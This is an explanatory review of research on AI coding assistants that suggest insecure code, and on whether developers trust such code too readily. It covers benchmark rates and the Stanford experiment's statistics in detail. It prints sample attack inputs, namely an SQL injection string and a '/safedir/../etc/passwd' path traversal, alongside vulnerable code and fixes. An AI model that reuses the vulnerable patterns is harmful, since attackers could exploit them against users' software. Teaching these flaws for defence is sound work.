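# Developer overconfidence and the acceptance of insecure AI code suggestions

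## How a suggested flaw reaches finished code

An AI coding assistant proposes program code while a person works. It runs on a large language model, which has learned from a huge body of text and code to continue whatever comes before. The first popular assistants, such as GitHub Copilot, mostly completed the line or function under the cursor. Newer ones answer requests in plain English, and coding agents edit files, run commands and propose whole changes with little supervision. Programmers adopted these tools quickly. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 76.7% of professional developers used AI tools in their work or planned to.

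Much of the resulting code works but is unsafe. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that an attacker can use. Code can be functionally correct, meaning that it does what the task asked for on ordinary inputs, and still have a serious flaw. Someone who watches the program run may well conclude that it is safe. Developers are overconfident when they rate code as more secure than an expert assessment finds it, and assistants may make this worse. In an experiment at Stanford, programmers with an assistant rated their code as more secure than programmers without one rated theirs.

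### From prompt to release

A suggestion is any code the assistant offers, from one line to a whole function or change. The assistant generates it from a prompt, which may be a typed request or the code already in the file. The prompt is the first place where someone could prevent a flaw. Morkonda and colleagues asked IBM's watsonx for a function that pings a web address. It returned seven lines that passed the user's text directly to the operating system, so a user could type a command in place of an address. When they added an instruction to validate and sanitize the input, it returned 36 lines that included the missing checks.

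The developer then reads or skims the suggestion. They may rely on the tool's output instead of checking it themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. They may also mistake the ease of reading and understanding the code, known as processing fluency, for a sign that it is correct. Tidy code with sensible variable names is easy to read whether or not it has a security flaw.

Acceptance is the decision to keep a suggestion, with or without edits. Because an edit can remove a flaw, intentionally or not, a flaw counts as accepted only if it remains after any edits.

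After a developer accepts a flawed suggestion, the flaw can still be caught before release. The developer runs tests, a colleague may review the change, and many teams also run a static analyser, a program that searches code for dangerous patterns without executing it. Each check can miss flaws it isn't designed to find, and ordinary tests, the most common check, aren't designed to find security flaws. After release, the next person to find the flaw may be a customer, an outside researcher or an attacker.

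### One database insert, written two ways

Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that adds a new member to a website's table of users. One possible suggestion builds the database command by joining pieces of text:

```python
def add_user(db, name):
    db.execute("INSERT INTO users (name, role) "
               "VALUES ('" + name + "', 'member')")
```

Another uses a prepared statement. The database receives the command with a placeholder, works out its structure, and only then receives the name, which it treats purely as data:

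```python
def add_user(db, name):
    db.execute("INSERT INTO users (name, role) "
               "VALUES (?, 'member')", (name,))
```

An ordinary test adds a user called Ada and checks that the table now holds a row with the name Ada and the role of member. Both functions pass. Now a visitor types this into the name field of the sign-up form:

```text
Eve', 'admin') --
```

The function that joins strings sends the database the following command:

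```sql
INSERT INTO users (name, role) VALUES ('Eve', 'admin') --', 'member')
```

The quotation mark after Eve ends the name early, the word "admin" takes the place meant for "member", and the two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, which the database skips. As a result, Eve becomes an administrator. Given the same input, the prepared statement creates an ordinary member and stores the whole input as the name. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language the command is written in.

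Whether a test exposes the problem depends partly on luck. A tester who tried only the name Ada would see no error, but the apostrophe in O'Brien would crash the string-joining version and might lead the tester to ask why.

Code written by models shows the same gap between working and safe. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 250 harmless-looking Python tasks and explicitly asked for secure code. A static analyser found a vulnerability in 23% of the outputs. More than half of these flawed programs, 12.7% of all outputs, still passed their unit tests (small automatic checks of what a piece of code does). The 23% is a poor guide to everyday work because the team picked kinds of task that tend to produce flaws, but this selection probably has less effect on the proportion of flawed programs that pass their tests.

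BaxBench, a harder test, starts up complete web applications and attacks them. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemma4-31B on it without mentioning security in the prompt. About 66% of the applications passed the functional tests and 34% passed both the functional and security tests, so roughly half of the working applications failed on security. The newest agents show a gap too. Compagna (2026), writing for the security vendor Endor Labs, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through the company's Codex agent, passed functional checks on 82.1% of a set of real-world coding tasks and security checks on 34.1%.

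### The chance that a flaw ships

The path from suggestion to release turns into a short multiplication:

P(flaw ships) = P(suggestion flawed) × P(accepted | flawed) × P(missed later | accepted)

The vertical bar means "given that", and the last term covers only flaws the developer has already accepted. As an invented example, if 40 in 100 suggestions for a risky task contain a flaw, the developer accepts 60% of the flawed ones, and later tests and reviews miss half of the flaws she accepted, then 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.12, so 12 in every 100 suggestions put a flaw into the released product. Halving any one factor reduces this to 6 if the other two stay the same.

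The formula always holds as arithmetic, but a change in one factor can change another. A better model might make fewer but subtler mistakes, which would lower the first factor and raise the second. A developer who knows that a scanner will run overnight may read the code less carefully. Measuring one factor alone, as most studies do, therefore doesn't show how many flaws ship.

The figure of 12 in 100 doesn't show that the assistant did any harm, because people wrote injectable database code for decades without help. Suppose that programmers working alone would write this flaw 24 times in 100, and that later checks would again miss half. Then 0.24 × 0.50 = 0.12, so the assistant has made no difference to the result, even though 40% of its suggestions were flawed. Showing that assistants make software less secure requires the rate for unaided programmers on the same task. Experiments measure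 it by comparing an assisted group, which has the AI assistant, with an unassisted group, which works without it.

Studies that compare the model's own code with human code have mostly been less careful. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, argue that both sides must get the same exercise, instructions and running environment, and they point to studies that fall short. In one, researchers gave the models descriptions and function headers taken from finished human code, so the models arguably started from a different task than the humans had. In another, people and models got the same prompts, but a single programmer wrote all the human code. Egli and Balebako find that the results conflict on whose code is more secure. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), however, describes the recent evidence as consistently showing more security problems in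 model code than in human-written baselines. Given how the comparisons were set up, Egli and Balebako's more cautious reading seems right for now.

### Readiness to accept and ability to tell

The middle factor, P(accepted | flawed), is where the developer's judgment comes in, and two quite different people can produce the same value. One may be unable to see the flaw. Another may be able to see it but let most things through. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two with a pair of measurements. H (for hits) is the share of flawed code that a reviewer rejects, and F (for false alarms) is the share of sound code that she rejects. From these come

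d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

A reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each piece of code. Flawed code arouses more suspicion on average, but some sound code seems more suspicious than some flawed code. Two bell curves of equal width represent her suspicion of sound code and of flawed code. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between their peaks, so it measures how well she can tell flawed code from sound code. The criterion, c, is how much suspicion she needs before she rejects something, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, so a reviewer with a higher c accepts code more readily.

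Three invented reviewers show how the numbers behave. Each sees 100 suggestions, of which 40 are flawed.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 16 | 12 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 24 | 5 |
| Carla | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 10 |

For Ana, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The difference, d′, is about 1.1, and minus half the sum is about 0.3. Ben has the same d′ but is readier to accept code, so he catches far fewer flaws than Ana and rejects less of the sound code. Carla catches more flaws than Ana and also rejects less of the sound code. A change in caution could not do both, so she must be better at telling flawed code from sound code.

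P(accepted | flawed) is 1 − H. The multiplication above uses Ben's value, 0.60, so 12 flaws ship per 100 suggestions. With Ana the number is 8, and with Carla it is 4. A stern warning might move Ben closer to Ana's result, but he would also reject more good code. To match Carla's, he would have to learn more about flaws or use a tool that shows him what he missed.

To measure any of this, experimenters must control what people see. They often use a planted flaw, an insecure suggestion shown to participants to see whether they accept it, which gives H. But if every suggestion in the experiment is flawed, F can't be measured, and an H of 0.40 could belong to Ben or to someone who rejects 40% of everything at random, whose d′ is zero. The experiment must include sound suggestions too, to distinguish the two. The formulas also assume that the two curves have the same width. With only a handful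 of participants, estimates of H and F are imprecise, so d′ and c from a small study should have wide error bars.

### How often models write insecure code

The usual starting point for measuring how often AI assistants suggest vulnerable code is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete programs in situations prone to well-known weaknesses. About 40% of the results were vulnerable. In most later tests, researchers likewise choose tasks where a flaw is likely, mention security little or not at all in the request, and count the vulnerable results. Many of these tests take their tasks from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software weakness.

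Morkonda and colleagues gave seven tools 81 such Python prompts. Depending on the tool, between 73% and 90% of the snippets had at least one vulnerability, with 995 vulnerabilities in 567 snippets overall. This doesn't show that models have got worse since 2021. The tools, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, were already old when the results appeared, and the researchers checked every snippet for all twelve weaknesses on their list, which gives a higher count than checking only for the one the prompt was meant to bring out. About a quarter of the 995 vulnerabilities come from switching on the debug mode of Flask, a toolkit for building websites in Python. Debug mode lets a visitor run code on the server, so it is a grave flaw in a live site, but a developer can switch it off before release by changing one setting.

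The longest series of tests on newer models comes from Veracode, which sells security scanning and so has an interest in the results. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, models introduced a known vulnerability in roughly 44% of tasks, almost the same as a year earlier. Veracode uses 80 tasks. It makes each one by replacing part of an existing function with a comment that describes the finished code, according to ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*. The prompts give no security guidance, and Veracode checks the output with its own static analyser.

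The 44% is an average over more than 100 models, many of them obsolete, so the separate scores are more useful. Among the eleven models in the 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, writing secure code on 68% of tasks, and six others scored between 50% and 53%. In August, the testing company's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reported a score of 70% for a successor. The top score on this test has hardly moved in nine months. SecurityBrief Asia's *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (2025) gave November 2025 scores of 70% for GPT-5 and 72% for the smaller GPT-5 Mini.

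Models avoid some types of flaw far more often than others. Those in the 2026 report avoided SQL injection 83% of the time, so the string-joining function above is now the exception. They avoided cross-site scripting, where a page runs a visitor's text as if it were part of the site's code, in only 15% of the relevant tasks. For log injection, where a visitor can forge entries in the system's records, the figure was 12%.

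Results vary widely between test sets, sometimes even for the same model. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues tested six commercial models on CyberNative, a public collection of coding tasks prone to vulnerabilities. When the prompts didn't mention security, only 21.8% of the outputs were safe on average. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20% in Python, whereas Veracode had scored it at 85% in Python that same month. Some CyberNative tasks explicitly ask for a dangerous operation, such as copying text into a space too small to hold it, so a model that does what the user asked fails. Refusals also count as failures. The 65-point gap shows that these percentages depend at least as much on the tasks as on the model.

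Results for cryptography also differ between benchmarks. The pass rate on Veracode's cryptographic algorithm tasks was 87%, but *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark devoted to cryptographic code, found at least one vulnerability in 74.2% of outputs from seven models under neutral prompts. The effect of asking for secure code also varies. It raised the share of safe outputs on CyberNative from 21.8% to 84.3%, but lowered the share of vulnerable outputs on the CIPHER tasks only from 74.2% to 71.7%. *Broken by Default* (2026) used formal verification (mathematical proof about what a program can do) to test seven mostly older models on 500 prompts and found that an average of 55.8% of outputs were vulnerable.

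On tasks that researchers chose because they are risky, current models write insecure code about 30% to 80% of the time when nobody mentions security. The rate across all coding requests must be lower, since plenty of code doesn't handle passwords, databases or untrusted input, but none of these studies measures how much lower.

The figures are also uncertain because whatever labels the code as flawed has its own sensitivity and criterion, just as a human reviewer does. Xu and colleagues ran several detectors over 400 flawed and 400 sound snippets from the CyberNative collection, and d′ and c can be calculated from their counts. CodeQL, a respected static analyser, rejected 37.5% of the flawed snippets and 37% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.01, no better than chance. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, caught 91% of the flaws but also rejected 76% of the sound code. Its d′ is about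 0.6, well below Ana's, and its c is about −1.0, which indicates a strong bias towards rejecting code. Some of those false alarms may be real weaknesses that the collection's labels missed. Xu and colleagues relied instead on a small model they had trained on this kind of data, and its accuracy dropped from 95.5% on the collection to 83.8% on fresh code that people had labelled by hand. Morkonda and colleagues used CodeQL together with GPT-4o. Their tasks and queries were different, so CodeQL's failure on CyberNative doesn't necessarily apply to their results, but the figures could easily be off by ten points or more in either direction.

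## The Stanford experiment and what it measured

The evidence that AI assistants make programmers overconfident about security starts with *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023). The Stanford team gave all the programmers the same tasks, but only some of them had an AI assistant. The team checked the finished code for security flaws and asked each programmer how secure they thought their code was. The team posted a first version of the paper in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the assistant was much cruder than today's.

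The experiment measured flaws only in the finished answers, which did not go through a later code review or scan. Unlike most tests of models, it included a comparison with unaided programmers.

### Participants, tasks and raters

The team recruited 54 people through mailing lists and word of mouth, paid each a $30 gift card, and kept the 47 who passed a screening question and finished. The question asked what a short loop does to the words "hello world" (it reverses them), so it excluded only people who couldn't read simple code. Of the 47, 66% were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals. The team randomly assigned 33 people to the assisted group and 14 to the unassisted group, choosing an uneven split partly to see more of how people used the assistant. Similar shares of the two groups had taken a security class (10 of the 33 and 4 of the 14), but only one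 person in the unassisted group wasn't a student.

The assistant was OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, which sat in a panel next to the code editor. Participants typed a prompt, read the output and copied it into the editor if they liked it. Everyone, with or without the assistant, could also look up anything in a web browser, so the experiment compares an assistant plus the web with the web alone. Participants read in the instructions that they would "solve a series of security-related programming problems", a more explicit prompt to think about security than most programmers get at work.

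Participants had up to two hours for six tasks in random order. Three Python tasks were to encrypt and decrypt text, sign a message, and open files only from one permitted directory. Another task was to write JavaScript that adds a row to a database, and another was to write C code that turns the number 7000000 into the text "7,000,000". The team left the sixth task, displaying a user's text in a browser window, out of the analysis because it proved too vague.

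Two of the researchers listed every mistake in the solutions and ranked the mistakes by severity. Two raters then sorted each answer into categories such as secure, partially secure and insecure. Their agreement on security was good for judgments of this kind. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.68 on the signing task to 0.88 on the directory task. Three of the researchers settled disagreements by majority vote. The researchers don't mention hiding from the raters which group an answer came from.

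### Secure answers on each task

The table shows the share of answers that the raters found fully secure. The head counts in brackets follow from the published percentages.

| Task | Assisted (33 people) | Unassisted (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption (Python) | 21% (7) | 43% (6) |
| Signing (Python) | 3% (1) | 21% (3) |
| Sandboxed directory (Python) | 12% (4) | 29% (4) |
| Database insert (JavaScript) | 36% (12) | 50% (7) |
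| Number formatting (C) | 21% (7) | 14% (2) |

Across all five tasks, 31 of the 165 assisted answers (19%) were secure, compared with 22 of the 70 unassisted answers (31%).

On the encryption task, 17 of the 33 assisted answers were outright insecure, compared with 2 of the 14 unassisted ones. Assisted participants more often used trivial ciphers, such as swapping each letter for another. Some mistakes were subtler. One participant, who had programmed for 48 years and had taken a security class, received code that used a well-regarded modern cipher but didn't return the authentication tag, the short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. Because the code left it out, he assumed he didn't need it.

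The signing task used ECDSA, a standard scheme for digital signatures. Each signature needs a fresh secret number, and an attacker who can predict that number can work out the signing key. The assistant often chose a library whose documentation warns that it is insecure. One participant, who had been programming for 44 years, got code that was missing an import. He worked out from the error messages which library it needed, wrote tests to check that the signatures worked, and submitted the answer when they passed. He checked the code more carefully than many people would, but he tested only whether it worked.

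However, the assisted group had fewer secure signing answers (3% against 21%) mainly because it had more answers that the raters couldn't classify (36% against 14%). Usually the code in these answers didn't run or was missing. The share of answers whose only security mistake was bad randomness was nearly the same in both groups, at 61% with the assistant and 64% without.

In the database insert task, the flaw was the same string-joining shown in the earlier SQL injection example. The C task gave no clear result because the assistant kept returning JavaScript or Go when people wanted C, many participants solved an easier version of the problem, and some answers were too broken to judge. Perry and colleagues, however, reported more integer overflows in the assisted group. Typically, the code multiplied a negative number by −1 to make it positive, which fails for the lowest possible value, −2147483648,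 because the highest is 2147483647.

People with only a browser did better on the other four tasks. In lecture slides about the study, Perry and colleagues suggest that this was because unassisted participants visited the documentation, while assisted ones relied on the assistant instead. If they are right, part of the harm came from replacing a better source with the assistant.

### A path check that trusts the first few characters

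Only the directory task stated a security requirement. Participants had to write a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, without allowing access to files outside a directory called "/safedir".

One assisted participant was a graduate student with twelve years of programming and no security class. He first asked for a function that opens a file, and got one that worked. He then added an instruction not to open files outside "/safedir". The assistant produced a function that returned nothing if the path didn't begin with "/safedir", and he used it. The code would have looked roughly like this:

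```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

It passes the obvious tests. The path "/safedir/notes.txt" opens, and "/etc/passwd", which holds the list of users on a Unix system, doesn't. An attacker could instead ask for this:

```text
/safedir/../etc/passwd
```

The path begins with "/safedir", so the check accepts it. But the operating system treats the two dots as "go up one level", leaves the permitted directory and opens the list of users. A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file system entry that points to another location, and it causes a similar problem. The researchers tested answers with the path "/safedir/b/a.txt", where "b" was a symlink to a directory outside "/safedir". A neighbouring directory called "/safedir-old" would also pass the check because its name starts with the same characters.

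The remedy is to resolve the path before checking it, which programmers call canonicalizing:

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    if not real.startswith("/safedir/"):
        return None
    return open(real)
```

`realpath` resolves `..` segments and symbolic links to find the file's true location, and the function then checks that location instead of the user's text. The raters classed an answer as secure if it stopped both tricks and as partially secure if it stopped only one. Of the assisted answers, 73% stopped neither, compared with 50% of the unassisted ones.

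The student asked for the protection in plain words and received a line of code that appears to provide it. He would have needed to know how file paths work to see the problem. According to Perry and colleagues, the participants who got this right either already knew about canonicalizing paths or came across it while searching the web.

### How firm the security result is

Perry and colleagues write in their abstract that people with an assistant produced "significantly less secure code". The abstract of a 2023 workshop version, also called *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, makes the same claim without "significantly". Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the assistant made no difference.

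The team's main model was a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a secure answer change with group, security training, student status and years of programming. With the five tasks pooled, the group effect has p = 0.056, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The coefficient of −0.63 means that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, ranges from odds about a quarter as high to no reduction. This interval may be too narrow, because each person contributed up to five answers and someone who is careless on one task is probably careless on others. The team doesn't describe any adjustment for this.

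The team also fitted the model to each task separately. Because running five tests raises the chance of a false positive, they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the next smallest with 0.02 and so on up to 0.05. By this standard, no single task showed a significant effect of the assistant. The smallest p-value for the group effect, on the encryption task, was 0.018, above its limit of 0.01. The other four (0.166, 0.254, 0.279 and 0.562) were far above theirs.

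These models also had little data for the number of characteristics they included. Only four people wrote secure signing code, and the model for that task used four characteristics to predict who would. Its standard error for student status is about 40 million, far too large for a usable estimate of the effect.

The significant results come from separate tests on each task, and the outcome changes from one task to the next:

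| Task | Outcome tested | Reported p |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Answer insecure | 0.017 |
| Encryption | Trivial cipher used | 0.018 |
| Signing | Answer fully secure | 0.039 |
| Sandboxed directory | Symlinks mishandled | 0.019 |
| Database insert | Open to SQL injection | 0.041 |

The evidence is weaker when every task is judged by the same outcome, the share of fully secure answers. The same kind of test (chi-squared) then gives p-values of about 0.13 for encryption, 0.04 for signing, 0.17 for the directory task and 0.38 for the database insert.

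Even the signing result depends on the choice of test. The chi-squared test uses an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are below about five. Here, if the assistant made no difference, the expected counts of secure answers would be about 2.8 assisted and 1.2 unassisted. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting every way four secure answers could fall among 47 people. It gives p of about 0.07 for the actual split, which was 1 of 33 assisted participants and 3 of 14 unassisted. The encryption result holds up better, because Fisher's test on the insecure answers gives p of about 0.02.

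The database result seems to contain an error. In the text, Perry and colleagues report that 36% of assisted and 7% of unassisted participants wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, with p = 0.041. Their table of results gives 21% for the unassisted group, which is 3 people instead of 1. The p-value is consistent with one person. With three, it would be about 0.3, which is not significant. The 7% and the p-value also appear in the 2022 preprint, which classified some answers differently and counted 64% of unassisted database answers as secure, compared with 50% in the later version. Most likely, Perry and colleagues reclassified the answers after the preprint but did not update the sentence.

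The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, and halving the odds of a secure answer would matter a great deal if the effect were real. But the unassisted group was so small that one person changes its percentages by seven points, and its 43% rate of secure encryption answers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 67%. The encryption task gives decent evidence of harm. The results of the other tasks lean in the same direction but are inconclusive.

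### Confidence in the finished code

After the tasks, participants rated a few statements about each task from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "I think I solved this task securely". Those with the AI assistant also rated "I trusted the AI to produce secure code".

On every task, the assisted group on average rated its answers as more secure than the unassisted group did. In the preprint, Perry and colleagues split the average ratings by whether the answer really was secure:

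| Task | Secure, assisted | Secure, unassisted | Insecure, assisted | Insecure, unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.11 | 3.43 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| Signing | 5.00 | 3.33 | 3.43 | 3.11 |
| Sandboxed directory | 3.25 | 3.40 | 3.94 | 3.33 |
| Database insert | 3.42 | 2.88 | 2.71 | 2.00 |
| Number formatting | 3.38 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 2.80 |

On all five tasks, participants who wrote insecure code were more confident that it was secure if they had used the assistant. The gap was widest for encryption, where assisted participants averaged 3.5 and the others 2.0. Most of the averages were fairly mild, however. A rating of 3.5 is midway between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree", so the typical assisted participant with insecure encryption code leaned towards thinking it was safe, without being certain.

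In the unassisted group, secure answers got higher average confidence ratings than insecure ones on every task, though only slightly higher on some. In the assisted group, this held for signing and the database insert, but on the other three tasks the people with insecure code were more confident. If the pattern is real, the assistant made confidence a worse guide to security, which is arguably more troubling than a general rise in confidence.

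The confidence result may not be real, because some of the averages come from very few people. The 2.0 for insecure encryption answers comes from two people in the published coding, and the 5.00 for signing comes from one. The team reports no significance test for any of the ratings, so the confidence result has weaker statistical support than the security result, although it is the more famous of the two.

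On every task, assisted participants with secure answers reported less trust in the assistant than those with insecure answers. In the published version, average trust was 1.5 for secure answers and 4.0 for insecure ones on the directory task, and 1.0 and 3.53 on the signing task, where the 1.0 is again one person's rating. People gave these ratings afterwards, so the ratings don't establish that distrust leads to better code. Someone who had caught the assistant in a mistake would have had good reason both to fix the code and to lower their trust rating. Knowing more about security could also lead to both secure code and lower trust. One participant, unsure whether an encryption key had to be prime, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

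### What group averages can show about overconfidence

Because participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, a difference between the average ratings of the whole groups is evidence about the assistant's effect. If the assisted group is more confident but its code is no better, then access to the assistant widened the gap, on average, between how good participants thought their code was and how good it actually was.

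The comparison of people who wrote insecure code, 3.5 against 2.0, is harder to interpret because the assistant may have changed who ended up in that category. In an invented group of ten programmers, five are strong, write secure code when they work alone and rate it 4. The other five are weak, write insecure code and rate it 2. Without the assistant, the average rating of insecure answers is 2.0. If all ten then get an assistant, and three of the strong programmers accept a flawed suggestion but still rate their code 4, the average for insecure answers rises to (5 × 2 + 3 × 4) ÷ 8 = 2.75, although nobody's rating has changed.

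In this example, the assistant made three programmers overconfident because they now give a 4 to flawed code. It made their code worse but didn't make them feel surer. A warning aimed at their feelings about the tool might do little for them, while a better suggestion would fix the problem. The published averages can't show whether overconfidence came from worse code or from greater confidence, and both may have contributed.

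The averages also don't show how many individuals were overconfident. Participants reported how much they agreed with a sentence, whereas the raters sorted code into categories, and there is no rule for which level of agreement a partially secure answer deserves. To show that an assistant makes a particular person overconfident, researchers would need that person's ratings with and without it on comparable tasks, and an expert assessment of the code each time. In this experiment, each participant worked either with the assistant or without it, but not both.

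### Copying, editing and prompting

As a rough measure of acceptance, Perry and colleagues also counted how often participants copied the assistant's output into their own editor. On the encryption task, people without security experience copied 22.4% of outputs and people with it copied 9.2%. On the database insert, the figures were 25.3% and 6.7%. The two groups differed little on the other tasks: they copied 15.0% and 16.7% for signing and 5.0% and 4.7% for the directory task, and neither group copied anything for C, where the output was seldom usable.

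Participants may rewrite or delete code after pasting it, so copying rates don't measure final acceptance. The published rates also combine flawed and sound outputs, so they can't show whether people with security experience had lower rates because they recognized bad code (a higher d′) or because they were choosier about everything (a lower c).

The researchers also measured the edit distance between each final answer and the closest output the assistant had given, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. They found that 87% of the secure answers "required significant edits from users", while insecure answers ranged widely. This does not show that editing suggestions produces safer code, because the 87% also includes answers from people who ignored the assistant and wrote the function themselves or adapted it from a web page.

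Only 1.0% of prompts mentioned security or safety, as in "make this more secure". These prompts came from 4.3% of users, which matches two people out of 47. All participants had heard at the start that the problems were security-related.

Participants mostly prompted with a task description (42.1% of prompts) or the opening line of a function for the assistant to complete (27.0%), and a prompt could count as both. A third of prompts closely resembled the assistant's previous output. These were common among prompts that led to acceptance, but much less common among those that led to both acceptance and a secure answer. Some participants repeatedly fed the output back in until the code worked. One of them settled on the assistant's choice of signing library this way and never revisited it. Participants accepted the output of 42.7% of prompts over 500 characters, against 15.7% of prompts under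 50 characters.

Temperature, the setting that controls how varied the output is, was also linked to security. Among participants who changed it, 20% of encryption answers were insecure, compared with 70% among those who left it alone. More varied output may have included better options. Perry and colleagues also acknowledge that people who are comfortable enough with a tool to adjust its settings may simply be better programmers.

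The team watched the screen recordings to trace the source of each mistake and found that the assistant was involved in most of them. For instance, 30% of assisted participants wrote database code vulnerable to SQL injection with the assistant's involvement, and 6% did so without it. The team attributed a mistake to the AI even when the user and a web page also contributed, and this method can't show whether the same person would have made the mistake without the assistant.

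The Stanford experiment studied people writing their own code with AI help. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how developers review changes written by AI, classes the experiment as one about code creation and perceived security, not review. Approving a finished change from a colleague or an agent is a different decision and involves less of the reviewer's own work.

### Whom the result applies to

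Perry and colleagues list several limitations of their study. Their participants were mainly university students, who probably don't represent the professional developers most likely to use assistants regularly. Professionals may know more about security and have stronger reasons to test their code, and a company's assistant may be adapted to its own codebase. Participants had a time limit, and a bad answer couldn't harm their jobs. The position of the assistant's panel and the delay before it answered may have affected the results. The researchers would also need a larger sample to detect subtler effects, such as the influence of a person's background or native language.

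The assistant's age also limits the study. Its underlying model often built database commands by joining strings, which current models mostly avoid, and it struggled to write C at all. A better assistant should lead to fewer such flaws. Its effect on confidence is harder to predict, because people may check a tool less when it is usually right.

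## What later experiments found

People often merge two claims from the Stanford experiment, that an assistant makes code less secure and that it makes developers more confident in the code's security. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), for example, sums up earlier research as a tendency towards less secure code combined, paradoxically, with more confidence in it. Either claim could be true without the other. An assistant that slightly improved developers' code but greatly increased their confidence in it would make their software safer while making them more overconfident.

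Several teams have since compared the security of code that people wrote with and without an assistant, and none found that the assistant made code significantly less secure overall. Fewer teams asked people how secure they thought their code was, and the ratings don't show a consistent effect.

### A shopping list in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, randomly split 58 students into two groups of 29 and gave them two weeks to write a shopping list program in C. The program stores its items in a linked list, where each item holds the memory address of the next. C leaves memory management to the programmer, so a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data. The students had to write eleven functions, such as adding an item, swapping two items and saving the list to a file. As they typed, one group saw suggestions in grey text from OpenAI's code-cushman-001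 model. The other group used the same editor with the suggestions switched off. When recruiting students, the researchers mentioned security as one of the things they might measure.

Automatic tools gave too many false alarms and missed too many flaws, so three of the researchers spent 22 hours reading all the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from. They classified each flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration and counted it as severe if its type was among the catalogue's 25 most dangerous.

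One second-year student handed in a function exactly as the assistant suggested it, and it passed the basic tests. The function writes an item's details as text into a block of memory, and a line near the top of the file set the limit at 100 characters. The suggested code did not enforce that limit, so a long enough item name would overwrite the memory after the block.

Overall, the assisted group had fewer severe flaws per line of code. In functions that passed their tests, its average was 22% lower. The 10% that people usually quote from this experiment is a margin the researchers chose in advance for a non-inferiority test. The test checked whether the assisted group's rate of severe flaws could be more than 10% above the other group's. It ruled this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed their tests, p was 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

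The result also depends on dividing by lines of code. The assisted students wrote more lines, and longer code has fewer flaws per line for the same number of flaws. Per function, the assisted group did slightly worse, averaging 2.21 severe flaws in functions that compiled, compared with 2.09 for the other group. Its total was also higher, at 451 severe flaws against 290, mostly because it got more functions to compile, 204 against 139.

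Sandoval and colleagues then traced each of the 564 flaws in the assisted group's code by comparing the final files with the suggestions each student had accepted. They attributed 63% of the flaws to code the students had written themselves and 36% to suggestions, with or without later edits. Suggestions made up about 34% of the lines, so suggested code had roughly as many flaws per line as the students' own.

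One flaw, called use after free, was more common in the assisted group. It often came from storing an item's name in the first of these two ways:

```c
node->item_name = item_name;          /* stores only the address */
node->item_name = strdup(item_name);  /* stores a copy of the text */
```

If the rest of the program later frees the memory at that address, the list will still point to it, even though it may then hold something else. Of the 24 assisted students whose final code had this flaw, 17 had the flaw appear first in a suggestion and 7 in their own code. The assistant also tended to repeat the flaw once it was in the file.

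These 24 students received 230 suggestions containing the flaw and accepted 53, or 23%. This is one of the few direct counts of how often people accept a particular flaw, but it isn't a good estimate of P(accepted | flawed) because it leaves out the assisted students who avoided the flaw. A new suggestion also appeared whenever someone paused, so many of the "rejections" may be cases where the student simply kept typing.

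### An easier and a harder problem

For *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) recruited 25 people, including 19 graduate students and two professionals. Each solved one C problem with GitHub Copilot and another without it, so differences in skill between people mattered less than in the earlier experiments. The researchers told everyone, aloud and in writing, to make their code secure. One problem was to write a sign-in function. The other, which turned out to be much harder, was to carry out the transactions listed in a file and then rename the file.

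Two reviewers checked each solution for 11 or 12 possible weaknesses, depending on the problem, and scored it by the percentage it avoided. The median score on the sign-in problem was 82% both with and without Copilot. On the harder problem, it was 54% with Copilot and 42% without. Asare and colleagues present this as a sign that Copilot helps with complex problems, but acknowledge that the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.36).

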